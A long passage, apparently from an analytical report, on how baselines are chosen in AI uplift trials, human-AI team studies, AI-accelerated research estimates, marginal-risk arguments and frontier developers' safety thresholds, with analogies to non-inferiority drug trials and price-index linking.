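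Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, which would turn 5% into 7%, or 50% into 71%. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. Under the model, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after finding that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the test they had registered in advance. It does agree with their step-by-step comparison, in which the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 steps.

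The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied beginners' success several times over, but it leaves open whether they gave modest help or none. Cheating can't explain the weak result, because only four people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, and even if all four had benefited fully, they would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%. A bigger limitation is that participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days.

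The two groups' opinions of AI also diverged over the eight weeks, which suggests that asking a control group how much AI would have helped is a poor substitute for a trial. People without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than aim for statistical power in such studies. Hong and colleagues' records of each step support part of this argument, because they revealed progress that the completion rates missed. But someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and that can't be estimated from a detailed description of nine successful people.

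### Experienced software developers

METR ran a trial in early 2025 that randomised tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and chance decided for each one whether they could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people had little effect on the comparison. The measure was

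change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the evidence for a slowdown is fairly good, but its size is uncertain. The developers had just worked both with and without AI and still wrongly believed it had made them faster, which is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

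These developers were also an unusually demanding baseline. They knew their own code well, like the maintainers who were much faster than METR's contractors, so they had less to gain from an assistant. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings.

For the tasks done without AI, the developers had to give up chatbots and AI code completion, but they could still use search engines that sometimes rely on AI. That may have made their work on those tasks slightly faster. Hong and colleagues blocked such help, so the two trials used different baselines even though both compared AI with no AI.

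### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published the results with a warning that they were unreliable. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

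According to METR (2026), the main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR doesn't know what share of tasks was held back.

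Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

Losing developers has the same effect if those keenest to use AI also gain the most from it. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining unassisted times were too short, which again makes AI look less helpful. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it also says that selection seems to affect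 only a minority of developers and tasks, and that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove some people away.

The 67% saving in the example has a flaw that Fogel's critics also found in the social saving of railroads. It assumes that the developer would have spent 20 hours on each long task without AI. If a task is worth only 5 hours of the developer's time, nobody would do it by hand, and AI creates a gain of 3 hours instead of a saving of 18. Similarly, some developers told METR that they choose different tasks when they have AI agents. Correcting for the missing tasks would raise the estimate of time saved more than the estimate of AI's value to these developers.

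Reliance on AI may bias the results in the opposite direction. The forum post *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who rely on AI have become slower without it, so their unassisted times in 2026 can't be compared with times from 2024. In its example, a task that took 8 hours without AI in 2024 takes 20 in 2026, though the post gives no measurements to support these numbers. If the task takes 6 hours with AI, the time saved rises from 25% to 70% even if the AI hasn't improved.

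The larger of those two percentages is what an employer would lose if its AI tools stopped working tomorrow, while the smaller is closer to what the employer has gained from AI since 2024. A trial that takes AI away from people who use it every day measures the loss, but readers will usually mistake it for the gain.

The post proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next model. Developers would be far more willing to join such a trial, and it suits a firm deciding whether to upgrade. But like any rolling baseline, it can hide the total effect of AI, which a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem.

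METR is considering several other designs. It could pay developers more for short, intensive experiments. It could also give everyone a fixed set of tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the ones they'd rather do with AI but would be less realistic than their own work. A third option is to have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce withholding, but even more developers would probably refuse to take part.

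### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Most uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and leave out the AI working alone. Suppose a person scores 70 on a task, an AI model scores 85, and the person using the model scores 80. The model raised the person's score by 10 points, but the two together scored 5 points lower than the model alone. An employer who sees only the 10-point gain may keep a person in a job that the model does better alone.

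*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two as a team. It defines augmentation as the team beating the person alone, and synergy as the team beating both the person and the AI. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, it found augmentation but not synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), an automated update by the same group, found the same pattern. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

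| Team's average advantage over | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The larger loss in 2026 is weak evidence that teams have got worse, because its 95% interval (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the earlier figure. The two numbers in the 2026 column also come from different sets of results. The comparison with people uses 1,955 results, but only 171 of those came from studies that also tested the AI alone.

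The second row is slightly unfair to the team because it compares the team with whichever of the other two scores turned out higher, and the higher score is more likely to have been lucky. With 50 people working alone and an equally uncertain AI score, luck would put the team about 0.08 standard deviations behind on average even if all three were equally good, which is too little to explain a loss of 0.35.

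These averages don't reliably predict results on any particular task, since results varied much more between studies than chance would produce. According to MIT Sloan, human-AI combinations worked best on tasks where people outperform the AI and on tasks that involve creating content. In one 2024 study, people working with AI judged the quality of medical evidence more accurately than people or AI did alone.

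The baseline in the second row also moves as AI improves. The team has to beat whichever is better alone, the person or the model, so the baseline switches from the person to the model once the model pulls ahead. *Cyborg evals* gives the history of chess as an example. AI overtook the best human players by about 2005, and for a few years a person with a chess program could still beat a program alone. According to the post, this advantage had gone by 2017. A weak player still plays far better with a modern program than without one, so augmentation is very large, but synergy is zero.

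### Standalone and marginal value

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain mathematically why a team can fall short of the AI alone. They define the value of any information as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected losses. An AI's standalone value, *v*(*A*), is what its advice would be worth to someone who knew nothing else about the case. Its marginal value to a person with information *H* is

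*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

where *v*(*A*, *H*) is the value of having both. What the person really gains is the marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice imperfectly.

A doctor with 100 patients shows how the pieces fit together.

| Who makes the diagnoses | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Someone who gives every patient the same diagnosis | 40 |
| The doctor alone | 20 |
| The AI alone | 15 |
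| The doctor with the AI, if the doctor uses it perfectly | 12 |
| The doctor with the AI, as it works in practice | 17 |

The AI's standalone value is 25 avoided mistakes (40 − 15), but its marginal value to this doctor is only 8 (20 − 12), because the doctor would have got most of the other cases right anyway. Imperfect use adds back 5 mistakes, so the real gain is 3. A trial with a control group of unassisted doctors would measure an uplift of 3 avoided mistakes, but it would not show that the AI alone would have avoided 2 more.

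People sometimes use AI imperfectly because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result raises it to 80%. An AI that has read the same test also reports 80%. The doctor has learned nothing new, but if she treats the AI as an independent opinion, she will become 94% sure. Amin and colleagues show that when the person's and the AI's information overlap moderately, this error can make people do worse with a weak AI than with none. A stronger AI makes up for the error, and eventually the AI does better alone than with a person. In their model, AI will always reach that point if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

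The marginal value can also be much larger than the standalone value. For example, suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, and its treatment is so unpleasant that it makes sense only when the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. The doctor and the AI have separate evidence, and either piece alone would raise the probability to 17%. That isn't enough to justify treatment, so each is useless by itself, but together they raise the probability to 80%. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards, so a benchmark score alone can't show how much a model will help a given person.

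In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should test people and AI together far more often. They believe that benchmarks that set AI against people encourage companies to build replacements for workers, and that developers neglect skills such as asking good questions because few tests reward them. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate when it works alone could make its human partner's decisions worse. They would keep standalone tests for quick screening and save trials with real participants for systems close to release.

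Kulveit and colleagues' claim about incentives is plausible but hard to test, since companies would want to automate work whatever the benchmarks measured. Their proposed experiment is valuable even if that claim is wrong. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems in open-source software: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together live, and a person and an AI taking turns. The results would show both uplift and synergy on the same tasks. The experiment would also test people without AI before and after the assisted session, to see whether short-term AI use changes their unassisted skill. The weak point is the condition with a person alone, because METR has already found that many developers won't agree to work without AI.

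### The pace of AI research without AI

METR studies developers partly because their productivity affects how fast AI research itself can go. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, progress could accelerate, so AI companies want to know how much of their pace comes from their own models. Anthropic, for example, uses a test that looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. Such a test needs an estimate of a pace that nobody can observe:

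acceleration due to AI = pace with AI ÷ pace without AI in the same period

The second pace is not the same as last year's pace. Suppose progress has risen from 10 units a year before AI tools to 20 units a year now.

| Pace today if AI tools did not exist | Possible reason | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The remaining problems are harder | 2.5 times |
| 10 | Nothing else has changed | 2.0 times |
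| 15 | More researchers and computing power | 1.3 times |

A doubling of the observed pace is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Because the definition also includes the word "sustained", the company has to estimate what its pace would have been without AI for the whole period. A company that uses AI to clear a backlog of old experiments might double its pace for a month and then slow down.

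Trials like METR's supply only part of that estimate. If coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 75% as long, or is 1.33 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, since the other half of the work would take as long as before. But researchers may switch to projects that need a lot of code once coding is faster, and timing the old kind of task wouldn't measure that gain.

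The pace of research without AI also gets harder to estimate every year. A company could in principle ban AI from a randomly chosen half of its research teams, but the ban would have to last for months, and the company would give up more progress as the tools improved. The banned teams might also be out of practice at working without AI, which would make AI's contribution look too large. Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is easier, but the developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

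The remaining option is to project the old pace forward, but the error compounds. If the pace without AI would have grown by somewhere between 0% and 20% a year, it would be 1.0 to 1.2 times the original after one year and 1.0 to 2.1 times after four. If the actual pace after four years were 2.4 times the original, AI could have multiplied the pace by anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and the company couldn't tell whether AI had doubled it. The range should arguably be wider, because without AI models, companies would have spent some of the money on more engineers and better conventional software.

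## Baselines in AI safety thresholds

AI companies publish safety policies that set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds often concern how much a model would help someone make a weapon or how much it would speed up AI research. Every such threshold needs a baseline, because a model's effect can only be measured against what people could do without it. Governments also need a baseline when they decide whether to restrict a model.

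### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to the risk already posed by existing tools and information. The term became common in the argument over open-weight models, which a developer can't take back after release. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined the marginal risk of these models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it, which might work like this for scam emails:

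1. Describe the threat, including who would send the emails and to whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, such as how much money people already lose to scams that criminals write themselves.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the problem worse.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the additional scams.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

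Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had often reached different conclusions because they covered different steps. They judged the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and the risk itself low for some, including using AI to find software flaws. They also warned that these assessments would change as models and defences improved, and the one for software soon did. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

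The 2024 definition allows two baselines, closed models or older technologies, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a harmful project succeeds 16% of the time with help from a new open-weight model.

| What people would use instead | Chance of success | Marginal risk of the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | +6 points |
| A stronger closed model that refuses to help | 12% | +4 points |
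| The same closed model, if its safeguards fail | 20% | −4 points |

The open model adds risk only if the closed model's safeguards usually work. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. At that rate, the closed model would give these attackers an average success rate of 16%, and the open model would add nothing. For people without that skill, the marginal risk would still be about four percentage points.

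In July 2024, the US government used marginal risk to decide its policy on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, considered what releasing a model's weights adds to the risks of AI in general. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised against restricting the release of weights and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

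Part of that evidence was to be the delay between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. Tracking this delay is sensible because the closed model gives officials advance notice of what anyone will soon be able to download. The notice is short, though, as the November 2025 update put the delay at less than a year.

### Dates in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

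OpenAI and Anthropic both use frozen baselines for some of their most serious thresholds, but they froze them at different dates. The OpenAI entries below come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the others come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the wording of OpenAI's framework.

| Threshold | What the company compares the model with | Date of the baseline |
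|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: helping novices with biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | 2021 |
| OpenAI: speeding up its own research | Its researchers' "2024 baseline" | 2024 |
| Anthropic: helping a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons | A world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" | 2023 |
| Anthropic: helping people with basic training make known weapons | Not stated | None |
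| Anthropic: automating AI research | Progress without significant help from AI | None |

Evaluators can approximate OpenAI's 2021 baseline with a control group that has the internet but no chatbots, like the one in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, so any help GPT-4 could give with new weapons doesn't count towards the threshold. The 2023 baseline is also harder to test against, because companies withdraw old models.

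Anthropic has a separate standard for safeguards. It recommends that every developer whose model passes one of the weapons thresholds make a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The policy gives no baseline for that phrase. A developer could compare its model with the tools of 2023 or with a rival's model that anyone can already use, and the second comparison would make the argument much easier.

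### The baseline for AI research

Anthropic changed the baseline of its AI research threshold within five months of introducing it. In February 2026 the test was whether AI could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, and not the productivity of researchers, since doubling the work that goes into research needn't double what comes out. In July it replaced the dated comparison with a more complicated one. Progress must now be at least twice as fast as both

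- the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and
- the fastest pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic explains "double" in terms of compound growth. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold, because two years' growth would happen in one.

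Because progress has to beat both baselines, only the higher one matters. Suppose the fastest past pace was 10 units a year.

| Pace expected today without AI | Pace that would meet the test |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 30 |

If the actual pace in the first row is still 10, AI is making research two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the test isn't met. Anthropic made the change for this case. It argues that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at a steady pace, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of a rapid acceleration. The revised test is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of how much the company depends on its models. Comparing the actual pace with the pace without AI would measure that dependence.

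On 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The pace may therefore have doubled, but the result doesn't establish that it did. The Indian Express explains in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The baseline is also imperfect. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work before October 2025, the earlier pace was faster than it would have been without AI, and 1.9 is an underestimate.

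Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Both can be true, since the rate of progress is a property of the company rather than of any single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models at that time was low.

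### What happens when a competitor has a similar model

Before February 2026, Anthropic's commitments depended much less on its competitors. In the 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. But under a footnote, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up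 less safe.

What Anthropic now promises depends on who else has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the competitors' safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
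| A competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row is missing from the policy's own list, but it follows from the other two. It is also the likeliest situation in a close race, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require good evidence, so when the evidence is poor, neither applies. (Another clause asks Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay.)

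Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the rewrite abandons the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He is right that the main promise is gone, although a footnote in the old version already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Whether the old promise was better depends on what a pause would achieve. Giving up the promise is a loss if rivals would slow down too, or if governments would take a pause as a warning. But if rivals would take the lead, a pause might delay a dangerous model by only a few months.

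Anthropic can still pause when no clause requires it, and it has done so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using new models to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company can more easily choose the shorter wait when it has not committed to either.

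OpenAI's clause applies only after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but it would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) listed the clause among the criticisms of the new framework.

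The conditions are stricter than that criticism might suggest, but two of them use rolling baselines. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 60%, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 61%. The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but it may not prevent several small ones, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it would compare each adjustment with the previous rules or the original ones.

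Anthropic takes more care to report both marginal and absolute risk. It promises that when it calls the marginal risk of its models low, it will also acknowledge any significant absolute risk. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

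### Five steps of four points

Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards whenever a new model makes a harmful project at least 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than the previous model did. With the tools that existed before AI, 10% of attempts succeed. Five models come out, and each raises the success rate by 4 points.

| Release | Success rate | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the frozen baseline |
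|---|---|---|---|
| Tools before AI | 10% | – | – |
| First | 14% | +4 | +4 |
| Second | 18% | +4 | +8 |
| Third | 22% | +4 | +12 |
| Fourth | 26% | +4 | +16 |
| Fifth | 30% | +4 | +20 |

The success rate triples even though no release reaches the limit. If the regulator had used the frozen baseline, the second release would have needed stronger safeguards.

The developer of the fifth model can still object to being held responsible for all 20 points. If 100 people attempt the project and the regulator blocks only that model, they will use the fourth one, and 26 will succeed instead of 30. A sixth model with a success rate of 28% would be 18 points above the frozen baseline, but blocking it would prevent no successes as long as people can get the fifth. The public would still lose whatever good the sixth model does.

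This objection depends on the earlier models remaining available, as open-weight models will. But if companies run the models on their own computers, a regulator could require safeguards on all five at once and prevent up to 20 successes. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and whether a risk is unavoidable depends on who is trying to prevent it. Anthropic can't remove the risk from a rival's closed model, but a government often can.

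Marginal risks also don't add up to the total risk when two models are interchangeable. Suppose companies A and B each release a model that raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, and having both is no better than having one. Withdrawing either model alone would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together add 20 points. If each company uses the other's model as its baseline, neither has a reason to act. An agreement between them or a rule that covers both would solve this, which is a good argument for Anthropic's view that the strictest standards have to apply to the whole industry.

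Small steps are also hard to measure. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%, and about 2,000 for a rise from 26% to 30%. Detecting the rise from 10% to 30% would take only about 60 per group. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. A regulator who relies on comparisons with the previous model would therefore usually find no significant difference, even if every model were more dangerous than the last.

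The success rate measured for a frozen baseline can become outdated as defences change. If companies that sell DNA start checking their orders more carefully, the success rate with the old tools might fall from 10% to 5%, and the rate with the fifth model from 30% to 15%. The fifth model would then add 10 percentage points instead of 20. Comparing the new 15% with the original 10% would understate this as 5 points, because the 10% was measured before screening improved. The regulator should freeze the tools but test them against current defences.

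A regulator can also set two limits, one on the rise since the previous release and one on the total rise since a fixed date. In the example, a total limit of 10 points would require a review at the third release, even though the limit on each release would not. The review could conclude that restricting only that model is pointless and all three need safeguards, or that better screening would do more. Reviewers would need the comparison with the previous release to decide this.

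### Biocreep

Medical researchers call this kind of accumulation "biocreep". When a good drug already exists, a company often runs a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether its new drug is worse by no more than a small acceptable amount, called the margin. A slightly worse drug can be worth having if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how biocreep occurs when a slightly inferior drug becomes the standard for the next trial and the cycle repeats.

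Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. Suppose drug A helps 20 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, and each later drug only just meets that standard.

| Drug | Least effect allowed if compared with the previous drug | Least effect allowed if compared with drug A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| D | 2.5 | 10 |

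With the rolling baseline, drug D could be almost useless and still pass. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine-prevention drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. That freezes the baseline, as in the last column.

The table shows the worst outcome the rules allow, which is much worse than what usually happens. Trials are designed so that a drug worse by the whole margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing, so four such drugs in a row would all pass about once in 2.5 million times. Drugs worse by half the margin are a more realistic danger. In a trial with a 90% chance of approving an equally good drug, one of these would pass about 37% of the time. Four in a row would all pass about 2% of the time, and together they would lose twice the margin.

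Poorly run non-inferiority trials are more likely to accept an inferior drug. When patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups' results become more alike, which makes a worse drug look equal. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when just 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Control participants who secretly use AI likewise make the two groups in an uplift trial look more alike.

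There is more evidence that trials leave room for biocreep than evidence of how often it happens. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment Effects on an Average*, an observational study of registered and published trials, reached the conclusion in its title, but a lack of protection isn't the same as an actual decline. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, a 2024 review, found that among analyses with a margin in percentage points, almost one in four gave a different result when the margin was recalculated. Ten that had claimed non-inferiority no longer met the standard, and none of the ten had included a warning about this possibility. These analyses show that a single non-inferiority result can be less secure than it looks. To establish biocreep, researchers would have to follow several generations of drugs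 for the same illness and compare the last with the first.

Margins in percentage points are unreliable because they allow a larger relative increase when the starting rate is lower. If researchers expect 10% of patients to have a heart attack, a margin of 3 points allows 30% more heart attacks. If they expect 5%, the same margin allows 60% more. A safety threshold set at a 5-point increase in a harmful project's chance of success has the same weakness. A rise from 1% to 5% would stay below the threshold, although it makes success five times as likely, while a rise from 50% to 55% would reach it.

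Small changes are more likely to accumulate in AI than in medicine. Drug companies aim to match the existing treatment, so small losses in one trial may be offset by gains in the next. AI companies intend each release to be more capable than the last, and the changes mostly go in the same direction. More capability doesn't always mean more risk, since safeguards and defences can improve too. But a low rate of biocreep among drugs would offer little reassurance about a series of AI models that are each compared only with the one before.

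## Keeping results comparable when the baseline moves

A regulator who compares each new AI model with both the previous release and a fixed starting point needs results that stay comparable for years. During that time, companies withdraw models, test questions leak onto the web, and better alternatives appear. Evaluators can keep an old baseline running, recalculate past results against a new one, or measure both baselines side by side and link the two series. All three methods require data saved before the baseline changes.

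### Frozen panels

A frozen panel is a set of archived models that evaluators rerun on the same tasks whenever they test a new model. Open-weight models work well for this because anyone with a copy can keep running them. Once a closed model is withdrawn, evaluators can use only its stored answers.

A model's score also depends on the prompt, the limit on the answer's length, and the "temperature", which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Evaluators therefore need to archive these settings, the grader and other software along with the model files, since the settings can seldom be reconstructed from published reports. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. Where several organisations had reported the same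 measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

A panel also helps evaluators notice when the test has changed. Suppose five archived models averaged 50% last year and average 53% this year. The model files are unchanged, so the extra three points must come from the software, the grader or luck. Without the panel, an evaluator might have attributed a similar gain in a new model's score to the model itself. Subtracting three points from the new model's score would be only a rough correction, because better software may help a strong model more than a weak one.

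The panel becomes less relevant with age, since few people choose between a new model and one from three years ago. Leaked tasks are a more serious problem because the higher scores they produce look like progress. Suppose a new model can solve 60% of the tasks unaided, but a fifth of the tasks were in its training data with their answers, and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 68% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). The archived models, which finished training before the leak, still score 50%, so the new model's lead grows from 10 points to 18.

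Evaluators can look for leaks by keeping some tasks private and comparing scores on the private and public sets. If the panel of archived models scores 50% on both, the sets are about equally hard for models that weren't trained on either. A new model that then scores 68% on the public set and 60% on the private one was probably trained on some of the public tasks. The private set needs protection because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers.

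### Recalculating past results

Recalculation is easy when evaluators have published raw scores. If a system scored 60 against a baseline of 50, and a new baseline scores 65 on the same tasks, the system goes from 10 points above the baseline to 5 points below it. Baseball-Reference could apply the 2013 replacement level to players who had retired decades earlier because the records of their seasons still existed.

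Evaluators need the score on every task to calculate an average of ratios. In this example, a system scores 10 on one task and 40 on another.

| | First task | Second task | Average ratio of system to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 10 | 40 | – |
| Old baseline | 10 | 20 | (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.50 |
| New baseline, version A | 20 | 20 | (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25 |
| New baseline, version B | 10 | 30 | (1 + 1.33) ÷ 2 = 1.17 |

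Both versions of the new baseline score 40 in total, but they give different averages, so the published 1.50 and the two baselines' totals aren't enough to work out the new result.

The new baseline must also have results on the old tasks, or the old systems must have results on the new ones. Statisticians who compile consumer price indices often lack the equivalent data. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a "basket" of goods and services, and when the basket changes, nobody may have recorded past prices for the new items. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a draft chapter for the international manual on these indices, gives an example in which brisket and corned beef join the basket. The statisticians use the price history of stew beef, a similar cut, for brisket. They find no close match for corned beef, so they use the average for all meat.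 (The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the finished manual as an official standard in March 2020, according to the IMF's *Update of the Consumer Price Index Manual*.)

The choice of substitute matters. In the example, stew beef rises by 131% between 2015 and December 2017, while meat as a whole rises by 111%. An evaluator who adds a coding task after an old model's withdrawal could similarly estimate the model's missing score from its average on other coding tasks or on all tasks. The evaluator should mark such results as estimates in the report and check whether using the other average would change the conclusion.

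### Linking two reference models

When recalculation is impossible, evaluators can link the old and new baselines by measuring one against the other. Suppose a system beat an old reference model, R1, in 75% of comparisons. Evaluators now use a new reference, R2, which beats R1 in 60%. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, so

odds that the system beats R2 = 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2

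Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a win rate of 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 66.7%. This prediction assumes that win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Subtracting percentages is the wrong method, although it looks simpler and comes close to the right answer here. R2 does 10 points better than an even match against R1, so subtracting 10 points from the system's 75% gives a prediction of 65%. The method's error is clear at other win rates.

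| System beats R1 | R2 beats R1 | Prediction from subtracting | Prediction from odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 65% | 66.7% |
| 98% | 80% | 68% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 5% | 105% | 96.6% |

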